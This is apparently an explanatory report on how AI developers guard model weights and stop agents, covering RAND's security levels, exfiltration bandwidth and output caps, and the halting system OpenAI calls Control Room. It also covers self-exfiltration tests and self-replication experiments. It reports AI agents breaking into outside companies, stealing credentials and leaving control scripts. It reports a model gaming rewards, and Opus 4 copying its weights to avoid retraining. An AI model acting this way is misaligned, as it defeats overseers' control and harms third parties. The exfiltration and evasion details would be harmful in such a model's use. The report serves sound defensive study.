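Automated red-teaming, in which a developer has AI agents attack its own systems, can find gaps between these controls. OpenAI argues for doing this continuously because infrastructure changes quickly, and several unrelated changes over a few weeks can together open a route that no engineer intended. Anthropic has used its models to probe its training and evaluation sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's October tests suggest that the method finds real weaknesses.

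### What the hardening cost, and who has checked it

Anthropic began its programme in April because it worried that Mythos had become a worthwhile target for well-funded attackers and that its own use of agents had outgrown its access controls. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic also uses automated tools to review changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect.

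After the July attack, OpenAI began its programme by pausing frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job what could resume. On August 18, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments. Safety and alignment work had priority. The expanded monitoring required roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored.

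These efforts were substantial, but the evidence that they worked comes mostly from the companies themselves. The companies have published lists of changes without saying how many accounts lost access or how many shared services remain. OpenAI's controls were still incomplete in September, when an agent reached the internet through name lookups. Cathedral's intrusion is the main test by an outsider, and it succeeded in a part of Anthropic that the published list of improvements barely covers.

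OpenAI has since hired Cathedral to help secure its own systems and is more than quadrupling its bug-bounty rewards for critical findings, according to *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (Wright, 2026). Both steps should bring more outside scrutiny, although a firm working for OpenAI may be less free to publish what it finds.

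## Model weights: storage, theft and self-exfiltration

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported losing model weights in the break-ins of 2026. A developer cannot recall copied weights the way it can replace a stolen password. Whoever steals the weights also avoids the cost of training the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model costs far less, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

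### Where the copies are

A model's weights exist in many copies, the first of which are made during training. The training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, so that engineers can resume after a crash or go back to an earlier version. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview and resumed from an older checkpoint because the model had started gaming its rewards.

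Researchers copy checkpoints to test them, train them further or study how they work. The developer loads the weights onto many inference servers to offer the model as a product. Some developers also let another organisation run the model on its own machines. RAND treats training, research, internal use, public service and installation on another organisation's machines as five environments that each need protection. A thief needs only the least protected copy, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route.

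In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that model weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects developers to confine the weights to data centres. RAND's second-lowest security level already rules out storing them on laptops.

The best-known leak of model weights came from copies that Meta gave to researchers. In early 2023 it shared the weights of its LLaMA model with those who applied, and by March somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. RAND counts one or perhaps two irreversible leaks of leading models, citing LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

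### The four steps of a theft

A thief first has to reach a place that holds the weights, for instance with a stolen login, through a software flaw or by walking into the building. The thief must then read the files, move them out and run them somewhere else. The theft fails if any of these steps fails, so a report that an intruder managed one step is little evidence that they managed the others.

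Encryption protects the second step. An intruder who copies an encrypted file cannot use it without the key. Developers keep the keys in a separate system, so someone who breaks into the storage must also break into that system.

Encryption protects the weights least where the model runs, because an inference server has to decrypt them before it can use them. An intruder who controls the server may then be able to read them in its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor keeps the data encrypted except in a sealed area, where only approved code can use the key. That code should decrypt the weights, run the model and release only its answer.

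Most experts RAND consulted agreed that confidential computing was the right next step. In 2024, however, the versions for graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, were not ready for everyday use and did not protect against physical attacks.

To run the copy, the thief needs suitable hardware and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND thinks the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

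### How long a terabyte takes to move

The third step is hard because the files are large. A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte. Copying it out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, a speed that many office connections reach. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days, and at 10 kilobits per second about 25 years. These figures assume the thief uses the full speed without a break.

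The size of model weights is one reason an agent with limited internet access has not stolen a model. In September 2026, OpenAI's agent sent 19 short questions to an outside chatbot through name lookups. If each was 200 characters long, together they came to less than 4 kilobytes, and a terabyte is over 250 million times as much. The agent's sandbox also did not hold the weights, so the agent had no model to send.

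Some unintended routes can carry much more data. In July, agents used OpenAI's package service to bring in a private 731-megabyte file they had taken from a Hugging Face user's account, according to OpenAI's technical report. A terabyte is nearly 1,400 times larger, and this file was coming in, not going out. Still, the episode shows that a developer can't assume an accidental route will be slow.

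A deliberate speed limit on outgoing data is more dependable. Most people who work with a model need to get only text or measurements out of it, and these are tiny next to the weights. A developer can therefore set a cap that many of these users would hardly notice but that would make stealing the weights take years. RAND gives the example of a server that accepts any amount of code and data but releases only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out a terabyte would take about 285 years. A cap also gives the developer more time to notice a theft in progress.

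### Smaller files, slow leaks and stolen drives

A thief may not need the whole terabyte of weights. Engineers often compress models by storing each parameter in 4 bits, and the compressed models still perform well. Many large models also consist of parts called experts, only a few of which process any given token. RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might be enough for dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the full file.

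| Outbound speed | Full model, 1 TB | At 4 bits per parameter, 500 GB | With a tenfold reduction, 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 13 years | 2.5 years |

The reduction matters most in the middle row, where it cuts the transfer from three months to nine days. Someone would probably notice a connection that ran at full speed for three months, but would have much less time to notice one that ran for nine days. The January 2026 intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for about seven months. At 10 kilobits per second, even the smallest file takes years to transfer, by which time newer models may well have overtaken the stolen one. But RAND says speed limits may stop being a workable defence if much smaller models become dangerous.

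Thieves can also leak weights slowly through several accounts. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month for each approved researcher and a limit of, for example, 50 accounts. One account would need 83 years to leak a terabyte, but 50 accounts together would need 20 months, or two months for the reduced 100-gigabyte version. An intruder with administrator rights might control many accounts at once.

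The developer therefore also needs a cap on the total. RAND's example is 1% of the size of the weights per year, or 10 gigabytes for this model. A single researcher using the full quota would exceed that, so the two example figures are incompatible for a model of this size.

The output of a public service is harder to cap because it is normally so large. For its second-highest security level, RAND proposes using hardware to limit the data leaving a protected installation each year to a small share of the size of the weights, such as 5%. For a terabyte model, that is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens of English text. That might be enough for one server, but not for a data centre serving a popular chatbot. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

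An intruder who controls a busy inference server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers to an accomplice posing as a customer. The developer therefore has to check the content of the output as well as its volume. RAND suggests raising an alert when a model produces large amounts of unreadable output, using a separate classifier to block suspicious answers, and making small random changes to outputs, which could corrupt hidden data. It considers the classifier and the random changes less reliable than most of its other measures because defences specific to AI are still new and changing fast.

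None of this stops a person who carries the files out. A cheap portable drive can hold a terabyte, and the amount of data on it doesn't affect how quickly someone can carry it out of the building. RAND lists seven physical routes, from secretly placing a small device near the machines to an armed break-in or a military takeover. It cites a 2007 robbery in which masked thieves stormed a data centre in Chicago. Encryption helps if the keys are kept elsewhere. RAND's highest security level would allow data to leave the isolated network only on media with at most a hundredth of the capacity needed for the full weights.

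### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* gave companies and governments a common way to describe how well a developer protects its models. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It identifies 38 ways an attacker could reach the weights, grouped into nine categories, including software flaws, stolen credentials, suppliers and bribery. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations.

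Each of the five levels, SL1 to SL5, is defined by the strongest attacker a system should be able to withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption, a record of who used the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, keys in a separate system, tracking of copies |
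| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few storage sites, no direct reading of the files, approval by several people for a full copy |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that cannot release the weights |

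Spending more on defending against one route of attack does not make up for neglecting another. A developer with excellent encryption can still lose its weights to a bribed employee. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Eight of the 38 routes are realistic only for attackers with state-level resources, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

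The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should be able to use the weights, and some insisted on no more than a few dozen. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

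RAND matched the levels to AI companies' voluntary safety policies and did not intend them as a formal standard. Those policies already named the kinds of attacker a model should be safe from but lacked concrete security plans. The framework remains in use. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same structure to a developer's technical know-how and identifies 44 ways it could leak.

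The levels sort attackers by their resources, so an AI agent is hard to place. An agent that works inside a company resembles the insiders of SL3. But RAND requires four independent layers of defence at SL4, compared with two at SL3, because it expects state hackers to have many unknown software flaws to exploit. OpenAI's agents found several such flaws within days in July. A developer that wants to keep its strongest models from accessing their own weights may therefore need some SL4 measures even if no foreign state is interested in it.

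### Approvals and restricted access

Most researchers can do their work without being able to copy the weights. At SL3, RAND recommends that even authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Such software might let a researcher run an input through the model and see the output. It has to be designed carefully, because a function that returns any single weight on request can be called repeatedly to copy them all.

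This restriction also affects safety research. Many common tools for debugging models and studying their internals need full access to the weights, so they don't meet the SL3 conditions. For such work, RAND proposes a room of computers with no outside connections, where researchers can use the weights freely but can't bring electronic devices in or out.

Several people have to approve each full copy of the weights, for example when a new data centre is being set up. One of them should be a senior executive, such as the head of security. RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to make copies. Two people also have to approve every change to the code that protects the weights, since anyone who could change that code on their own could get around the other rules.

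Requiring two approvals gives little protection if one intruder controls both accounts. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours before a change takes effect, so an attacker can't propose, approve and apply it overnight. The delay is particularly useful against AI agents, which can work through many accounts much faster than staff can read alerts.

Developers can also put a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has a reason to visit, and treat any attempt to open the file as a sign of an intruder. RAND includes such traps at SL3 but notes that many experts doubt they work.

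### Where developers stand in 2026

There is little public evidence on how well developers protect their weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that two people now had to authorise access to weights and that it had begun to limit outbound bandwidth. Its 2026 programme, described in the previous section, further restricted standing access and outgoing traffic.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was tightening control over access to model weights, but gave no details. Its technical report says it now checks approved network connections for data theft and unusual volumes of traffic. Volume checks are well suited to protecting weights because few other files in a research cluster are as large.

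Several of these measures resemble items from SL3, which rules out permanent access and limits how fast data can leave. In their August accounts, neither company mentions the hardware-enforced output limits of SL4 or says which RAND level it thinks it has reached. RAND wrote in July 2026 that most leading developers might already be taking the lower-level measures it recommends for protecting technical know-how. Many of the same basic measures also protect weights.

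Recent break-ins are limited evidence of how secure model weights are. OpenAI admitted that its research environment lacked independent layers of defence, but that environment was built to run agents' code, and the weights may have been better protected. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach the weights in October, but neither company has said that Cathedral tried to.

### Stolen access, leaked code and distillation

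News of a "stolen model" can refer to several different events, and only one of them is weight theft.

| Event | What the other party gets | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | The files that make up the model | Nothing to the copy itself |
| Stolen access to a running model | Answers, for as long as the login works | Cancel the login or stop the service |
| Leaked source code | Instructions for training, running or using a model | Replace any exposed passwords, but not take back the ideas |
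| Distillation | A different model that imitates the original | Block the accounts that collect its answers |

A criminal with a stolen login uses the model on the developer's servers, so the developer can see the requests, apply its filters and cut off access. The developer can do none of this if the criminal steals the weights instead.

Source code may show a competitor how a developer trains its models, but without the weights the competitor still has to do the training. For example, the private repositories that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face in July were source code and gave them no model. Know-how is also harder to protect than weights because, as RAND points out, it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

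Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models, and OpenAI mentions using internal models as teachers. The student may learn much of what the teacher can do, but it has its own weights and will differ from the teacher in ways that are hard to predict.

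A related method, model extraction, uses a model's answers to reconstruct the model itself, which is closer to stealing the weights. RAND's experts agreed that they were very uncertain how well either method works against large models.

Distillation became a diplomatic issue in 2026. On September 8, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use forbid customers to build competing models this way, but distillation is not illegal in itself. Reuters reported in November that, in talks with the US that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique.

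A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have been catching up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors. Distillation does not require copying the model's weights.

Encryption and limits on full copies don't prevent distillation, because it uses answers that the model gives through its normal service. RAND recommends looking for unusual numbers and patterns of questions. The developer has to look at all its customers together, since a company can spread its questions over many accounts. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes to the weights only because its report covers imitating a model as well as copying it.

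### Tests of self-exfiltration

A model might also try to copy out its own weights. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) describes two kinds of test with Opus 4, both in fictional settings.

In one kind of test, Anthropic told Opus 4 in the prompt that it had already copied its weights out of Anthropic and was now running on a rented cloud server. The prompt also said that Anthropic had not authorised this, that nobody was directly watching the model's actions, and that the model should continue to make itself independent. Notes supposedly from the model's own earlier work set out what to do next. Opus 4 generally carried on, and in the published example it never questioned whether it should.

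Anthropic attributes this mainly to too much obedience, with the model following instructions that seemed to come from an earlier copy of itself much as it would follow a user's. That seems right, because the prompt asked for exactly this behaviour. The test is therefore better evidence of how readily Opus 4 went along with a bad plan than of any wish to escape. Anthropic's ordinary training had hardly discouraged the behaviour, and specific training against it was added only very late, so the released model still largely behaved this way.

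In the other kind of test, the model had to take the first step itself. Anthropic reports that Opus 4 tried to copy its weights only "in a few instances" and gives no rate, though the same document gives a rate of 84% for one version of a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer. The attempts to copy weights generally occurred when the model was about to undergo retraining that was clearly extremely harmful and contrary to its values, and could also send its weights to an outside group that was prepared to look after them.

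In the published example, Opus 4 found evidence that its developers planned to retrain it for the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company. The model used a backup tool to send nine weight files to an outside organisation, then wrote a note explaining its decision. The files were fictional, and Anthropic says the scenario stretched plausibility.

These results show that Opus 4 could be led to attempt self-exfiltration, but they don't show that it could succeed. The fictional backup tool worked on the first try, whereas a real theft would have required the model to find the weights, get the key and move a very large file past whatever network controls were in place. Anthropic was not very worried, because it believed its security could stop a model as capable as Opus 4 and because the model rarely started such attempts.

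The first of these reasons gets weaker as models improve. In the sandbox test described earlier, from the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model broke out of a real sandbox when asked, but its weights were on a separate system it couldn't reach. Anthropic describes a single attempt, so this test doesn't provide a rate either.

The 2025 tests examined whether a model would take its weights if doing so were easy, while the 2026 test examined whether a model could get past a real barrier when asked. Testing both together would require a realistic copy of a weight store, filled with worthless files. RAND recommends something similar for SL4, in which software placed next to the weights constantly tries to copy itself and contact the internet, so that the developer learns at once if the isolation fails. This would test the barrier without depending on a model's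 willingness to attack it.

The July attack offers some indirect evidence about whether models are willing to copy their own weights. OpenAI's agents had administrator rights on several systems and stole many kinds of data, but OpenAI describes no attempt by them to copy their weights. However, the agents were trying to pass a hacking test, and their weights would not have helped with that, so the attack is weak evidence of what the same models would do if they had a reason to copy themselves elsewhere.

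### The lockdown after July 2026

OpenAI's technical report contains no sign that weights were stolen, but it does not say whether the agents could have reached any. Its final pages list the main events from April to July 20, and none of them involves weights. The list includes the 956 secrets that agents read on July 19, but the report does not say whether any of these would have given access to stored weights.

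OpenAI nevertheless locked down the weights of the research model behind most of the attack, along with those of related models.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By July 23 | OpenAI shut down all known work with this family of models and locked down the weights |
| July 25 | It stopped all training and inference with the research model and with models derived from it |
| July 28 | It announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and barred researchers from using it |
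| July 29 | It shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little use |

OpenAI also moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and deleted the copies it found in their original research locations. Copies are hard to track. Six days before the July 29 shutdown, OpenAI had reported that all the family's work had stopped, but it then found one more version still in use. RAND's SL2 already includes regular searches of developers' networks for stray copies.

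By the time of the August 26 technical report, OpenAI had begun to rekey the checkpoints, or encrypt them again with new keys. Old keys can't decrypt the rekeyed files, so this is a sensible precaution after an intruder has read hundreds of secrets. It would not protect a copy that had already been copied out of OpenAI's systems along with its old key.

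## Operating outside the developer's control

A stolen copy of a model does nothing until someone or something runs it. Once it is running on a stranger's computer, its developer cannot switch it off. People call this an AI on the loose, but they also use the phrase for two other situations where somebody can still cut the AI off quite easily.

### Three situations, three ways to stop them

An external copy is a set of weights that runs on computers the developer doesn't control and needs nothing more from the developer. A tethered agent is a program on an outside computer that still calls the developer's model. Its harness and tools can be anywhere, but it can't decide what to do next without a reply from the developer's inference servers. Leftovers are the accounts, credentials and scripts that remain after a run ends. A script can repeat its instructions for months, but it can't work out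 how to get past a new obstacle.

| Situation | Where the model runs | Who can stop it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| External copy | On somebody else's computers | Whoever owns those computers or rents them out | Shut down every machine that runs a copy |
| Tethered agent | On the developer's servers | The developer | Refuse its requests for inference |
| Leftovers | Nowhere | The host of each account or script, and the issuer of each credential | Close the account, delete the script, replace the credential |

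An external copy is the clearest case of persistent external operation. A tethered agent counts only if the developer can't identify its requests, for example because it uses keys stolen from many customers.

A tethered agent can also start something harder to stop. In an experiment described below, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a freely available model on another machine. The model ran entirely on that machine, so cutting off Claude would not have affected it.

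### What an external copy needs

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues gave an early definition of the ability to operate outside a developer's control, which they called autonomous replication and adaptation. An agent with this ability can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges it meets "in the wild". Most experiments since then have concentrated on copying, which is only one part of the definition.

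To operate outside the developer's control, an agent first needs a copy of the model's weights. Getting them out of a developer's storage is hard, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer can't stop the copies other people run.

The agent then needs computers that can run the weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by Air, Volkov and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, provides a starting point for estimating the hardware needed and its cost. They ran Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on two H100 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and renting the two chips costs $5–8 an hour.

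The trillion-parameter model from the previous section takes up 1 terabyte. It would need 13 such chips just to hold the weights, plus memory for the text it is processing, so a more realistic minimum is 16 chips, or two ordinary eight-chip servers. The table scales up Palisade's price per chip.

| Version of the model | Size | H100 chips | Cost per hour | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
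| Full model | 1 TB | 16 | $40–64 | $29,000–46,000 |
| At 4 bits per parameter | 500 GB | 8 | $20–32 | $14,000–23,000 |
| With a tenfold reduction | 100 GB | 2 | $5–8 | $3,600–5,800 |

These are rough figures for one working copy. Newer chips with more memory would reduce the number needed, while heavy use would increase it. The two servers for the full model need a fast connection between them, so a copy spread across ordinary home computers would be very slow.

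A criminal gang could easily pay these bills, but an AI acting alone would have to earn or steal the money and then get past any identity checks the cloud company makes. At Irregular, Claude Mythos 5 got around its lack of money by finding a free email provider, but renting a cluster of graphics processors is much harder.

An AI that hijacks machines doesn't have to pay for computing power or pass an identity check. But it has to find machines that have suitable chips and that it can break into, and Air and colleagues note that few servers on the internet have such chips. The owners of these servers also pay a lot for them and may notice when someone else is using them.

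A running copy also needs somebody or something to restart it after a crash, replace expired logins and move it when a machine becomes unavailable. Several copies in different places would help the AI survive attempts to remove it, but each would need its own full set of chips. Ten copies of the full trillion-parameter model would cost roughly $290,000–460,000 a month. This makes large models much less suited to spreading than small ones.

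### RepliBench and the separate skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released RepliBench in 2025 to measure several of these skills. Its 20 evaluations cover obtaining weights and computing power, installing a copy of the model, and keeping access to the machine it runs on. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep their access to it.

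RepliBench scores each skill separately, so a high average doesn't show that a model could carry out the whole sequence. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps and could not retry, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The tasks are also simplified versions of the real ones. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to. AISI had not seen any model attempt it spontaneously.

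### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made the much stronger claim, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, that agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, could already copy themselves. They reported that the agents could also use copying to avoid being shut down and create a chain of copies.

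In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan extended the work in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They found that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could replicate themselves, and that more capable models tended to do better.

These results seem to contradict those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own models and judged the risk of self-replication minimal. The Fudan researchers say they followed the same evaluation protocol. But much of the disagreement is about what counts as self-replication. According to Air and colleagues, the agent in the 2025 study had direct access to the machine it was copying itself to. One 32-billion-parameter model succeeded in 70% of attempts under those conditions.

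The Fudan agents copied a large folder to another machine and got a model to run there without help. This takes some skill, but system administrators do it every day. The agents did not have to steal guarded weights or break into a computer, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI could escape a developer that was trying to contain it.

### Palisade's test with a break-in

Palisade's 2026 experiment also required the agent to break into a machine. Each run began with two containers on a GPU server, joined by an isolated network. The agent worked in one, and the other held a web application that had a deliberate security flaw and stored a login for the machine it ran on. Palisade prompted the agent to exploit the application, obtain the login and install a working copy of a model, including its harness. A run counted as successful if the copy answered requests.

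The open-weight models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not, because they had no access to their own weights, which are on their developers' servers. Palisade gave them the Qwen3.5-122B weights to install instead. Their high scores therefore show that they can install another company's model, not that they can escape.

| Model running the agent | Working copies, excluding refusals | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all runs |
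|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense in a test of capability, since anyone with open weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. But it makes a large difference to the results, because Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, often on the grounds that the break-in was unauthorised.

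Almost all of Claude's improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but started the copied model in only four. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took full control in 35 of 36 runs and started the copied model in 34. In 2025, AISI had identified installing a model on a new machine as one of the weak points, and Opus 4.6 had largely overcome it in this simple setting.

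Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one run, Palisade started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. The model broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there, and its copies then did the same in Finland and India. Each target had a different kind of flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help, and Palisade ended it while the last copy was still working.

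This run proves that such a chain is possible, but the repeated tests better indicate how reliable one would be. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second link and 6% at the third, excluding refusals. For the number of copies to grow, each copy must produce more than one successor before somebody removes it. At a 6% success rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor, or about 70 if refusals at the third link count as failures. A copy can keep trying, though, and a model retrained not to refuse would need fewer attempts.

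Palisade made the break-in easy. The agent knew the target's address, each application had one simple flaw, and there were no defences such as intrusion detection. Every target also had a suitable graphics processor and enough disk space. Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could find such machines on the internet, which they think is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

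The table compares the three lines of work on the conditions that matter most for an escape.

| Test | Did the model have to steal guarded weights? | Were the targets real? | Did anyone try to remove a working copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench, 2025 | Only as a separate, simplified task | No, simplified versions of real tasks | No; keeping access was a separate, simplified task |
| Fudan, 2024–25 | No, the models were open-weight | No, the researchers' own test systems | No, though the 2024 study included avoiding shutdown |
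| Palisade, 2026 | No, the weights were on the agent's machine | No, though one chain ran on rented machines in four countries | No |

Nobody has published a test in which defenders searched for copies of an AI model while the copies tried to survive. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because a copy that lasts a year is a very different problem from one that lasts an hour.

### What was outside in July 2026

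In its account of the July attack, OpenAI doesn't describe any copy of a model outside its own systems. Its technical report consistently calls the agents' runs evaluation workloads, meaning tests on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI began stopping them on July 19 and had blocked any new run of ExploitGym by the next day. The agents controlled machines at Modal and Hugging Face, but OpenAI describes them using those machines to run commands, relay traffic and store data, and doesn't mention them running a model there.

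The agents were therefore at most tethered, and may not have got even that far, because their harness seems to have stayed inside OpenAI along with the model. They would then have operated the outside machines by remote control. The attack began to fade when many of the agents stopped at once on July 12, which fits this reading.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point during the attack, but that ability was of little use to Hugging Face while OpenAI didn't know what the agents were doing.

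The agents did leave things outside, and OpenAI could not remove most of them by itself.

| What the agents put or used outside | What it did | Who could deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| A control script on Hugging Face's servers | Ran commands that agents had written | Hugging Face |
| A public Hugging Face dataset | Carried commands to the script and results back | Hugging Face |
| A storage account belonging to another company's customer | Held stolen credentials and attack code | The customer or the storage company |
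| A test application on Modal | Gave agents a base, which they connected to Hugging Face's private network | The customer or Modal; Hugging Face could cut the network connection |
| A copy of the package service's signing key | Could be used to forge administrator logins | OpenAI, by replacing the key |

The control script was less independent than it looked. Every five seconds it checked the dataset for new commands, ran any it found and uploaded the results. If every agent had stopped, the script could have kept checking, but it would have had no new commands to run. Deleting the dataset would also have cut it off from its instructions.

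What one agent leaves behind becomes dangerous again when another agent finds it, as happened with the stolen signing key on July 19. During the attack, a separate run also read four files of results that the script had uploaded, and did so without accessing the compromised servers.

Stopping the runs did not clean up everything inside OpenAI either. Early on July 20, responders separately shut down six groups of containers that agents had started in the company's cluster. The containers were running as ordinary programs on OpenAI's machines, so they would not necessarily have ended with the runs that created them.

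### Halting inference

The most direct way for a developer to stop a tethered agent is to refuse to run the model for it. OpenAI's central system for halting jobs within 35 seconds does this. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks model jobs across the company's research infrastructure and can pause or stop them.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. Models that monitor other models send the system the job's identity. When the job next requests inference, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software caches recent permission decisions instead of looking up each one again. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

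The system also refuses requests if it breaks down or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. If a job is an agent that can attack the infrastructure around it, disabling the system would therefore also cut the agent off. But a fault in Control Room could stop a great deal of legitimate research. By November 10, the system covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company was adding others. OpenAI says its public services have a more centralised design and already had their own emergency procedures.

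OpenAI's 35-second limit for stopping a training job starts when a person or an automated system decides to halt it. On July 19 and September 20, OpenAI's staff took hours to halt the job after an alert. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if its monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. If this works, it removes the human delay in the case where speed matters most to people outside the company.

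Control Room can't stop an external copy, because the copy doesn't use OpenAI for inference. It also can't stop a script that needs no model. Control Room depends on OpenAI knowing what is running on its machines. In July, OpenAI overlooked a version of the research model, and a central list of jobs should make that kind of oversight less likely.

### Revoking credentials and switching off machines

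Revoking credentials is the main way to deal with what an agent leaves behind, and it also limits what a tethered agent can do while its model is still running. The company that issued a credential has to revoke it. In July, the agents had used credentials for more than one company's service, so a complete clean-up meant contacting several parties.

Responders also have to decide how quickly to delete what they find. If OpenAI had deleted the files in the outside storage account without first saving copies, it might have taken longer to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

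Whoever controls the hardware can act against an external copy. A cloud provider can switch off a rented machine or close the account that pays for it, regardless of who made the model. But the provider first has to know which machine is running the copy. Running a large model on rented graphics processors is normal, and so is transferring a hundred gigabytes of weights. Air and colleagues point out that a spreading agent would produce signals, such as network scanning and unusual chip use, but that many of these also occur in legitimate AI work.

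The agents in Palisade's test also varied how they moved the weights and set up each copy, so defenders could not rely on a fixed pattern. In a minority of successful runs, an agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. A limit on outgoing traffic, which works well for a developer guarding secret weights, would not have stopped those agents.

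If replication attempts succeed often, copies could spread faster than companies detect them. One replication took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's test, whereas Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. Stopping even Palisade's short chain would have required action at three cloud companies in four countries. If the companies had missed one machine, the copy there could have started replicating again.

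### How close is it?

Palisade concludes that "autonomous self-replication is no longer hypothetical". This is correct for small open-weight models attacking poorly defended targets. The strongest reason to think the danger goes further is that a sufficiently capable agent may soon be able to combine what agents did separately in the Palisade test and the July attack. Palisade's agents installed working models, but they attacked easy, artificial targets. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents broke into the production servers of a real company with its own security staff, though they did not install a model.

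A criminal accomplice could also remove several obstacles by providing money and accounts, choosing the targets and retraining an open-weight model so that it doesn't refuse. Palisade's Qwen3.6-27B needs only one A100, an older data-centre chip that rents for $1–2 an hour. Nobody has to steal weights, and the model doesn't have to try to escape. Deliberate release by people therefore seems the more immediate danger.

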